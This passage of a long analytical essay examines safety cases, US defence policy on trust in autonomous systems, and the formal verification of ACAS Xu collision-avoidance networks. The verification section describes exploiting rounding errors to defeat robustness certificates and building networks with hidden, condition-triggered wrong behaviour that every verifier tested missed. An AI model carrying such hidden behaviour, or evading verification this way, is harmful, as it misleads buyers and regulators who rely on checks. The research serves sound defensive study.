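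Wilkinson replies that British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously because of confirmation bias, and that the Nimrod safety case was a badly flawed example. The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but its customer was the project team whose work needed checking. An offshore regulator does not depend on the oil company in this way. Wilkinson's argument is therefore strongest where the challengers have the time and expertise to read the case and the power to reject it.

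Other engineers doubt that safety cases are unusually prone to bias. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, one writes that companies submit the same arguments about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case assessors, and that both approach them in the same way. This is only one person's experience, but people who certify a product against fixed rules may also want it to pass.

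### Arguments that list their own weaknesses

Matthew Squair proposed on the same mailing list that engineers treat "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis, which others must challenge with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepts it. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Squair (2014) said he would have more faith in a case that argued why the system was *unsafe*.

A less drastic approach is to record possible defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be unsupported. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a maintenance log that shows fuel in the bay. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim. For example, if the coupling tests used new parts, that removes a reason for thinking the old couplings don't leak, without showing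 that they do.

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their revision of the method. They ask engineers to search for defeaters, record what they find, and build countercases that argue against the system. They also want most steps in the argument to be deductive, so that if the supporting claims are true, the main claim must be too. In the fuel example, the engineers could not infer that the bay was safe from three reassuring claims alone. They would also have to claim that they had considered every way a fire could start, and a critic could then attack that claim.

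Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend "confirmation measures", which assess how strongly evidence supports a claim. These can distinguish between certificates that might look equally impressive in a folder of evidence. One measure divides the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose sound couplings pass a visual inspection 99 percent of the time, but couplings that leak only under refuelling pressure pass 90 percent of the time. The ratio is 1.1, so a pass should raise an engineer's confidence that a coupling is sound from 50 percent to only about 52 percent. If sound couplings also pass a pressure test 99 percent of the time, but leaky ones pass just 5 percent of the time, the ratio is about 20, and a pass should raise confidence from 50 percent to about 95 percent.

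Such numbers are useful for comparing tests, but less useful for summing up a whole case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA report, found little evidence that methods for calculating overall confidence give trustworthy results. Proponents of these methods usually offered one example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

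Assurance 2.0 would have made the Nimrod's problems harder to overlook, but might not have stopped the approval. BAE Systems' reports already contained many "Open" hazards, which are much like unresolved defeaters. Listing weaknesses helps only if somebody reads the list and refuses to approve the case while serious ones remain.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They find little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, but add that one could ask the same question about any safety activity.

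Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore safety case regime started, so they cannot show whether it made platforms safer.

Disasters are also too rare for a simple comparison. Suppose an industry has one major disaster every twenty years on average, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of twenty years without a disaster would rise from 37 percent to 61 percent, so such a period would be only weak evidence that safety cases worked. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that their rate does not track the risk of major explosions and fires. The reforms after Piper Alpha also changed the regulator and many working practices,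 so it would be hard to credit any improvement to safety cases alone.

The best support Wilkinson offers is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found "good support" for the view that the offshore regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were mixed on whether the regulations improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. However, the review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, which do not show that accidents fell.

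## Defence programmes that require trust in autonomous systems

The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system too readily. By the late 2010s, many American defence officials worried instead that soldiers and pilots would refuse to use autonomous systems at all. They funded research and issued policies to promote trust, trustworthiness or assurance, and which term they chose affected what people then measured.

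### Four DARPA programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early military research. In 2017 it began Explainable AI, a four-year programme to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Since the goal was appropriate trust, a research team could succeed by lowering a user's trust in a system that was about to make a mistake. The teams added explanations to image classifiers and simulated vehicles, then measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, did their task better, and relied on the system at the right times.

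The programme's managers reported in a 2021 retrospective that users preferred systems that provided explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Reading the explanations could also take so much effort that performance fell. User satisfaction was therefore poor evidence that users trusted a system appropriately.

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017, aimed at "continual assurance" of machines with trained components. DARPA defined this as assurance of safety and correct function that engineers give provisionally during design, then monitor and update while the machine operates. The definition does not mention anyone's attitude toward the machine. The evidence for assurance consisted of proofs about neural networks, monitors that run alongside them, and assurance cases that engineers can revise.

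One application was an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Engineers can't prove that the estimate is right for every image, so they add a monitor and a simpler controller. The monitor checks for unfamiliar images or a drift to one side, and the controller slows or stops the aircraft when the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can then try to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway even if the network's estimate is wrong, provided that the monitor raises the alarm in time.

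Air Combat Evolution, which began in 2019, had the most direct goal, to "increase trust in combat autonomy" through dogfighting. In simulated fights in August 2020, a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The result measured skill rather than trust, and it overstated that skill because the program always had its opponent's exact position.

DARPA's researchers planned to measure pilots' trust in AI during flights in an L-29 jet trainer. A pilot in the back seat would work on a battle-management task on a screen while the AI seemed to fly the jet. A safety pilot in front would actually carry out the AI's commands. Sensors would record where the back-seat pilot was looking. A pilot who often looked up to check on the aircraft presumably trusted the AI less than one who stayed with the task.

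Eye tracking is a good measure of reliance, but it can't show whether the reliance is wise. A pilot may stop looking up because the AI flies well or because an uneventful hour has dulled the pilot's attention, and the eye-tracking record could be the same in both cases. To tell these apart, researchers would have to make the AI fly badly now and then and see which pilots noticed. DARPA's longer description of the programme includes calibrating trust as well as increasing it, so the aim was more balanced than the headline suggested.

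In 2022 DARPA announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. For example, if a network reported a truck on a roof, a rule that trucks stay on roads would flag the report as doubtful. DARPA wanted systems that were "robust, assured, and therefore trustworthy". It planned to test them on reconnaissance missions over a crowded city and judge them by how well they resisted disturbances, how predictable they were against a specification, and the evidence about their risks. The word "therefore" implies that trustworthiness depends only on the machine and the evidence about it, so a system could count as trustworthy even if its operators habitually misused it.

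### The 2021 memo and the weapons directive

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo with six "foundational tenets" for responsible AI. Under "Warfighter Trust", she promised education and training, and a testing framework that used "real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics, and user feedback", to ensure "trusted and trustworthy AI capabilities". Under "Requirements Validation", she told officials to incorporate responsible AI into all applicable AI requirements, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approved for the armed forces as a whole.

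"Trusted and trustworthy" at least distinguishes two properties, but the tenet sets no level for either and gives neither priority when they conflict. The department's 2022 implementation plan, known as the Pathway, improved the wording. Its goal for the same tenet was for operators to know the technology well enough to have "justified confidence" in it, which rules out confidence based on a good demonstration or an order.

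The Pathway also presented trust as a way to speed up adoption. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, summarises the reasoning that responsible AI would foster trust and so overcome hesitancy. Officials likewise told GAO that the department's Responsible AI Division existed to accelerate adoption "by building trust" through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. This assumes that the tests will go well. A rigorous test that exposes a serious fault should reduce trust and slow adoption, so a division whose job is to speed up adoption has a reason not to look for serious faults.

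The rules for weapons rely much less on trust, and a test team can collect evidence on each requirement without asking whether anybody trusts the weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets guidelines to "minimize the probability and consequences of" failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires verification, validation and realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator. After software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work. Trained operators must also be able to readily understand the weapon's controls.

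The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the policy office and later co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, told Breaking Defense (2023) that one aim was "clarifying the language to ensure a common understanding". He called the revision "not a major policy change". The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

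In a memorandum that CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates to June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommended using it to tighten the definitions, because even "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

The requirements tenet became somewhat weaker for a different reason. In August 2025 the Pentagon told the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to stop validating the individual services' requirements, which removed one stage at which someone might have checked them against the tenets.

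### Tate's objection to "building in" trust

Tate, the analyst who defines assurance as an authority's justified confidence, made the fullest case against how officials and contractors were talking about trust. In a 2021 paper, he argued that "trust" covers several different needs, and that it is "simply wrong" to think designers and testers can build any important kind of trust into a system.

The argument starts from his three conditions for a trustworthy system: it dependably does its job well when people use it correctly, it dependably avoids undesirable actions, and the people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

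A self-driving car might drive well for hours and then need its bored occupant to take over within a second. Even if every component worked as designed, the car would fail the third condition, because people are bad at watching a machine that hardly ever needs them. Tate also cites software that helps radiologists read mammograms. It improved their performance in controlled experiments, but in clinics it raised costs without improving detection. One proposed explanation is that people work differently when they know they are in an experiment. If so, even a trial with real users can give misleading results.

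A system can be trustworthy without being assured, because the authority that permits its use may still lack enough justified confidence in it. The confidence required depends on who must have it and on the risks and benefits, and the evidence may not justify that much. Tate compares this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry.

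This is why he objects to "building in". A watchmaker working alone can build accuracy into a watch, but trust forms in other people, changes as they gain experience, and depends on their training and what else they have heard. Different people also need different evidence. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight. That might reassure a passenger, but a regulator could not use it. Transparency doesn't remove the problem, since an explanation that helps a pilot decide when to take over may be useless to the official who decides whether the aircraft can fly.

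Tate's best example comes from a 2020 report on testing by Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz. Flournoy had been the Pentagon's policy chief, and Haines soon became director of national intelligence. They wrote that the ultimate goal of testing should be "to build trust" with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who decides whether to delegate a task to it, by giving them relevant data they can easily understand.

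According to Tate, "trust" here covers two needs. The commander needs assurance before deploying the system. The operator needs appropriate reliance, which means delegating the right tasks at the right moments. Such reliance depends on the interface, training and practice as well as on test results. A commander could be right to approve a drone with a 95 percent success rate, but an operator who knows only that figure can't tell which of the drone's labels to check.

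The passage is less confused than Tate makes it sound. It names the two people and their two decisions, and says those decisions need data rather than reassurance. Its weakness is that it assumes one remedy, clear test data, will serve both.

### The case for trust as a design goal

Officials who want trust as a design goal can begin with Tate's own third condition, that people must dependably use the system correctly. To meet it, designers have to care about what those people will believe and do. Tate says that the hardware and software determine much of this, and that later changes to training or the interface generally cannot repair a bad choice. It would be odd to tell designers that operators' trust is critical and then leave it out of their goals.

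Operators who trust a system too little also lose its benefits. A unit may ignore the warnings of a good sensor, and a pilot may switch off software that has been proved correct. Some combat tasks leave no time to decide whether to trust a machine, so operators have to form that judgement in training. Programmes that measured only proofs and failure rates would miss whether operators trust a system enough to use it.

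These are good reasons to study trust and design for it, but they don't justify "increase trust" as a requirement, because that goal has no upper limit. Explainable AI's "appropriately trust" is better, because it amounts to calibrated trust. Tate's claim that trust cannot be built in is a little too strong. He shows only that designers cannot guarantee trust by themselves. They can still affect how likely trust is to match what the system does, and they can test whether it matches.

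Interviews with British defence staff suggest that it would be hard to write one requirement for everybody. For *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) worked with an unnamed defence organisation. They call their research mixed-methods, but its data are ten online interviews of about an hour each, held over a year. The participants included two Army majors, an Air Force veteran who had become a software safety specialist and regulator, an Army reservist, a designer of autonomous submarines, several human-factors specialists and a head of innovation in counter-terrorism policing.

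Most of the ten defined trust in terms of reliability and confidence. Beyond that, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard found three ways of talking about it:

- Absolute trust means handing over control completely. One participant called it "the ability to be hands off".
- Interactional trust is conditional, and rises or falls as a person works with the system.
- Self-based trust rests on the person's own ability to understand the system, control it and step in.

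Only a minority of interviewees expressed absolute trust in autonomous systems, and most were sceptical of new technology. The researchers report that less senior people and those in land forces tended towards absolute trust, while pilots tended towards self-based trust. They connect absolute trust to obeying orders. Ten interviews are too few to establish this pattern, and the quotations fit it only loosely. For example, it was the Air Force veteran who said "I trust something because I'm told to". The Army major who said that trust equals less death also described trust as something people earn through hardship, and as "me knowing" that the system works.

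The technical interviews are more relevant to the Flournoy passage. The regulator said that many operators do not understand probabilities or graphs, so the data that would satisfy a commander might mean little to an operator. Another participant admitted that it was "quite nice to go with" the system's advice when tired and overloaded. The researchers recommend visual displays and involving users more to enhance trust, though they did not test whether either would make trust more accurate. The policing specialist thought informed decision-making was a more valuable skill than trust.

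### Turning "operators shall trust the system" into tests

Tate proposes replacing general talk of trust with a list that states which stakeholder needs which claim, at what level of confidence, and on what evidence. Take the camera drone that labels vehicles for an analyst, and suppose its makers have now added a label for ambulances. The contract contains the line "Operators shall trust the system." A contractor could satisfy it with a handsome display and a questionnaire. The buyer could ask for this instead:

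| Stakeholder | Claim | Confidence | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who approves flights | At least 98 percent of two-hour sorties end without a failure | 90 percent | 114 sorties with no failure |
| Commander who acts on the labels | At least 95 percent of labels are right in daylight from 300 metres | 95 percent | 59 randomly chosen vehicles with no wrong label |
| Medical service | At least 99 percent of ambulances get the right label | 99 percent | 459 ambulances with no wrong label |
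| Analysts, and the officer who trains them | At normal workload, analysts question at least 80 percent of wrong labels and at most 10 percent of right ones | 90 percent for each half | 40 analysts in simulated sorties: at least 36 question a planted wrong label, and at most one questions a right label that the testers picked in advance |

The sample sizes in the top three rows come from a short calculation. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To reach confidence C, the testers choose n so that a system no better than the required rate has at most a 1 − C chance of passing. For the commander's claim, 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05, so a classifier with a true success rate below 95 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of 59 straight successes. The analysts' figures follow the same logic but allow a few errors.

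Because the 59-vehicle test allows no errors, a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time would still fail it 45 times in 100. The testers could instead use 93 vehicles and allow one error. This would give the commander the same protection, and this classifier would pass about 76 percent of the time. These figures assume that the trials are independent. Fifty-nine trucks from one convoy on one sunny morning are much weaker evidence than 59 independent trials. For the same reason, the analysts' test takes one wrong and one right label from each of 40 people rather than 40 of each from one person.

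The row about analysts is the closest replacement for the original sentence, but it can lead to the opposite verdict. Suppose the drone labels 100 vehicles and gets five wrong. Analysts who believe every label would pass on all five errors. They would score very well on a questionnaire about trust but fail the new test. Analysts who only just meet the new claim would pass on about one error, but they would also question nine or ten correct labels. Analysts who trusted nothing would question all 100 labels and also fail.

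Even with the requirement rewritten, somebody has to decide whether 99 percent is good enough for ambulances, and the medical service and the gun crew may disagree. The daylight claim doesn't cover dusk. And, as with the Nimrod's list of open hazards, the figures protect people only if an official is willing to withhold approval when the drone fails to meet them.

### Speed as the goal in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

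He also required officials to track how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and mission figures. Usage measures reliance, which can rise as easily because people are overworked or ordered to use a system as because the system is good. Mission impact is a better guide, if mistakes are recorded too.

Hegseth wants AI in operators' hands early, with feedback "within days not years", and there is a reasonable argument for this. If people behave differently in laboratories, as the mammogram studies suggest, fielding a system may be the best way to find out whether they use it correctly. Delay can also cause deaths if the older method is worse. But mistakes can do more harm on a battlefield than on a test range, and feedback from users will miss errors that they never notice.

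The strategy calls for new AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Each new classifier on the drone would require repeating the tests with vehicles, ambulances and analysts, because it might make different errors from the old one. The 114 sorties probably wouldn't need repeating, as the motors and battery would be unchanged. A programme that cannot repeat the other tests within 30 days has to skip some or miss the deadline.

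Hegseth kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning. Under a heading about "hard-nosed realism", he ordered the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military uses. The second order led to the contract clause at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. Neither order concerns an operator's reliance or a weapon's failure rate. The strategy requires officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, though it does not repeal the 2021 tenets by name.

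Assurance returned in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which requires national security agencies to assure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. It defines reliability almost exactly as ISO/IEC does for systems, but leaves out the time interval, so an engineer could not calculate a reliability figure from the definition alone. Its definition of robustness is more demanding than ISO/IEC's because it includes circumstances outside a system's intended operating conditions. The White House also applies "assurance" to supply, meaning that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, a condition that a system could meet while still giving wrong answers.

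### What GAO's survey shows about wording

GAO published its report on October 14, 2026. Its auditors had surveyed ten parts of the department, including the armed services, about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials told the auditors that requirements for their projects weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in these four cases "no requirements" matched the tenets. Under NPR's wording, the requirements might contradict the tenets, while EconoTimes' wording suggests that nobody wrote the tenets into the projects. Neither version establishes that a system was unsafe or untested, because whether a project's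 paperwork mentions the tenets doesn't show how thoroughly the team tested the system.

The survey result can't be generalised to the whole department. The ten projects were not a random sample of the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, and some were at an early stage. The officials were also describing their own projects. According to EconoTimes, they answered between June and August 2025, so Hegseth's January strategy could not have affected the result.

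An answer more relevant to "warfighter trust" came from three officials who did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although monitoring is one of the few concrete measures in the tenet. The tenet is clear enough on this point, so vague wording is a poor explanation for their uncertainty. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, gave NPR a better one. She said the tenets came in a memo rather than a department instruction, as something the department "has signaled" that people should implement.

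The Responsible AI Division was also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts and did not expect to fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were unfinished. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) also reports that, in the survey, the Marine Corps complained that it could not get responsible AI tools on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that it could not see enough of how its contractors' proprietary models worked.

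More exact language might have made the neglect easier to see, though it would not have filled the seven empty posts or given the Air Force access to the contractors' models. An auditor can ask whether 40 analysts took a test and how many passed, but has to rely on an official's opinion to learn whether a requirement is "aligned" with warfighter trust. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had not carried out either by October 22.

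## "Verified" neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme counted proofs about neural networks as evidence for assurance. Researchers have tested many methods of producing such proofs on a set of 45 small networks that advise a drone on how to avoid other aircraft.

The networks are an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the drone version of a new family of collision avoidance systems. When another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near, ACAS Xu advises the drone to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its designers worked out in advance the best advice for a vast number of situations and stored it in a table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for an aircraft's certified electronics, so researchers trained the networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

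Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time has its own network, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn to either side (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong turn to either side (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

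Each network has 300 internal nodes in six layers. Each node multiplies every value from the previous layer by a fixed weight, adds the results, and then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### A claim about every input in a set

Engineers had tested earlier collision avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that such testing is not enough for a neural network, because its inputs vary continuously and it could give bad advice somewhere between the simulated points. They developed a program, also called Reluplex, to look for proofs about the network's behaviour instead.

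A proof about a network f shows that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. In one such claim, X is a set of head-on encounters. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone. The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Y is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network must advise a turn. X contains infinitely many encounters, so testing could not cover them all.

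A toy network shows how a proof can cover them all. Take

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1, and suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1. The quickest method is to work out the range of each part separately. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU also lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It ignores the fact that the first part can reach 1 only when x₂ is 0, and then the second part is 0.

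Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU keeps its input, so y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x₂, which is at most 1.

One of these cases must apply to any input, so y ≤ 1 for all of them.

Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It first allows values that break the ReLU rule at some nodes, then repairs them one by one. It avoids most of the casework by splitting into cases only at a node that has needed five repairs. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the claim holds. The head-on claim took an average of 1,240 splits per network. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method will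 be fast for every network.

### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues checked ten such claims, which they called properties. They checked some on nearly all the networks and others on only one.

| Property | Situation | What the network should do | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Keep the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | Held for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
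| 2 | Same as property 1 | Never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice | Held for 1; failed for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Held for 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone | Not advise "clear of conflict" | Held for 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Held for 1 |
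| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Advise "clear of conflict" | Held for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Ran out of time for 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advise "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failed for 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice "weak right" | Advise a strong left turn | Held for 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Advise "clear of conflict" | Held for 1 |

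Of the 171 checks, 130 produced a proof, 36 found a counterexample and five ran out of time. Property 2 accounted for 35 of the counterexamples. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so one that has just advised a turn may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the fault lay in the property. The remaining counterexample, for property 8, exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which the researchers planned to correct by retraining.

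"Verified" can therefore mean either that somebody checked a property or that the property holds. The distinction matters more now that the checks are easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs each settled all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu benchmark, a slightly larger version of this set, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. In 2017, the proofs of property 1 alone took about 110 hours. The three programs agreed that 139 of the claims hold and that the other 47, about a quarter, have counterexamples.

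Later descriptions of the 2017 work were less specific. *DeepSafe* (2017) states that Reluplex had been "successfully applied to a real-world family of deep neural networks" designed to control ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues had also called the networks "real-world", but added that they were an early prototype. Someone who read only the *DeepSafe* description could easily conclude that a collision avoidance system had passed a safety check.

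### Certified robustness

A few ranges of numbers can describe a set of head-on encounters, but not the set of all pictures of trucks. Researchers who want proofs about image classifiers therefore start from one picture. They let X be all the pictures that differ from it by at most a small ε in every pixel, and Y be the outputs that give the same label. If every picture in X produces an output in Y, the network is certifiably robust at the original picture. Katz and colleagues tested the same kind of claim on one ACAS Xu network at five input points. At three of them, the advice stayed the same for every change up to the largest size they tried. At the other two, the largest safe change was between a quarter and a half of that size.

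Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change up to a permitted size, ε, would alter the label. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to score well on this measure. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, one network labels 83.5 percent of the test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent when ε is 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The verifier reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 6.6 percent of the images. A similar network, trained for larger changes, has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2 percent and a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent when ε is 8/255.

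These proofs address a real threat, an enemy who makes tiny changes to an image. They are much less relevant to the drone whose classifier fails at dusk, because dusk changes most pixels by far more than 2/255. Some researchers have tried to prove robustness to more natural changes, such as camera movement. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns an indoor robot's camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

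The word "certified" is also likely to confuse people in aviation, where it means a regulator has approved a product. A network with 66 percent certified accuracy has no such approval, and a regulator would probably consider that figure far too low.

### Rounding errors

The toy proof treated x₁ and x₂ as exact numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, because the format cannot store the next whole number. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the number format and on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

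Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error was too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee that Reluplex was sound, meaning that it would never report that a false claim holds. The 2017 results were therefore not quite proofs by the strict standard that Cohn applied to the VIPER chip.

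In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker could exploit rounding errors. They took images for which a verifier called MIPVerify had certified a network as robust, and darkened each one until the verifier could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. Finally, they made tiny random adjustments to the result, looking for one where rounding errors made the network give the wrong label. They tried this on 64 images with five common ways of running the network, and found counterexamples to the verifier's result in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the method of calculation with the largest rounding errors, which is also one of the faster methods.

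Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the very edge of what the verifier would accept. Few ordinary images are so close to it, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of robustness proofs are wrong. But certified robustness is supposed to hold against an enemy who can choose the image. Jia and Rinard reject the idea of adding a safety margin, for example by proving robustness for changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. They argue that nobody has shown how large the margin would have to be, and that for some networks it might be much larger than this.

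### Verifiers and deployed networks

Some newer verifiers allow for their own rounding errors. Their answers are correct for the network as a mathematical function, but the network that runs on a particular computer is a slightly different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls correctness for the mathematical function theoretical soundness and correctness for the running network practical soundness, and proves that the first does not imply the second.

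Szász and colleagues also built networks to exploit the difference. Each contained a hidden sum like the one above, whose result depends on the number format or the order of addition. The network switched to wrong answers if the result indicated that it was running in the targeted conditions. One network labelled 98.11 percent of handwritten digits correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 percent with 32-bit numbers. The researchers tested ten combinations of verifier and settings, and all ten missed the hidden behaviour in this kind of network.

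Ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce such a network. The result matters most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to check a network from a supplier they don't fully trust. In one of the hardest cases for the verifiers, the hidden behaviour never appeared in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, though they argue that a sound verifier should still have found it.

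An obvious remedy is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding, instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems, with 15 minutes for each. Most answers were inconclusive, and 3 percent were wrong.

Specialised verifiers do much better, but they can contain ordinary bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions and made one such error. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (written largely by AI from informal instructions), came second with none, and NeuralSAT came fourth with 94. The organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, so answering raises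 a program's expected score if it has more than a 93.75 percent chance of being right. This rule is sensible for a contest, but it would not be an acceptable standard of proof for an aircraft.

It is also easier to catch a program that wrongly reports that a claim is false, because the organisers can run its counterexample through the network. If a program wrongly reports that a claim holds, they may not find out unless another program finds a counterexample. Designers therefore planted counterexamples in some of the questions. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every program to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

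### Collisions in the flight loop

Even a perfect verifier would not settle the most important question about ACAS Xu, whether it prevents collisions, because each of the ten properties concerns one piece of advice at one moment. In the head-on encounters of property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The network's advice to turn is reassuring, but the turn would come too late to prevent a collision.

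*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the networks in a loop to find out whether their advice keeps aircraft apart. Once a second, the network gives advice, the drone turns, and the new positions become the next inputs. The analysis favours the networks by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone follows all advice exactly and immediately. A near-collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have lost vertical separation.

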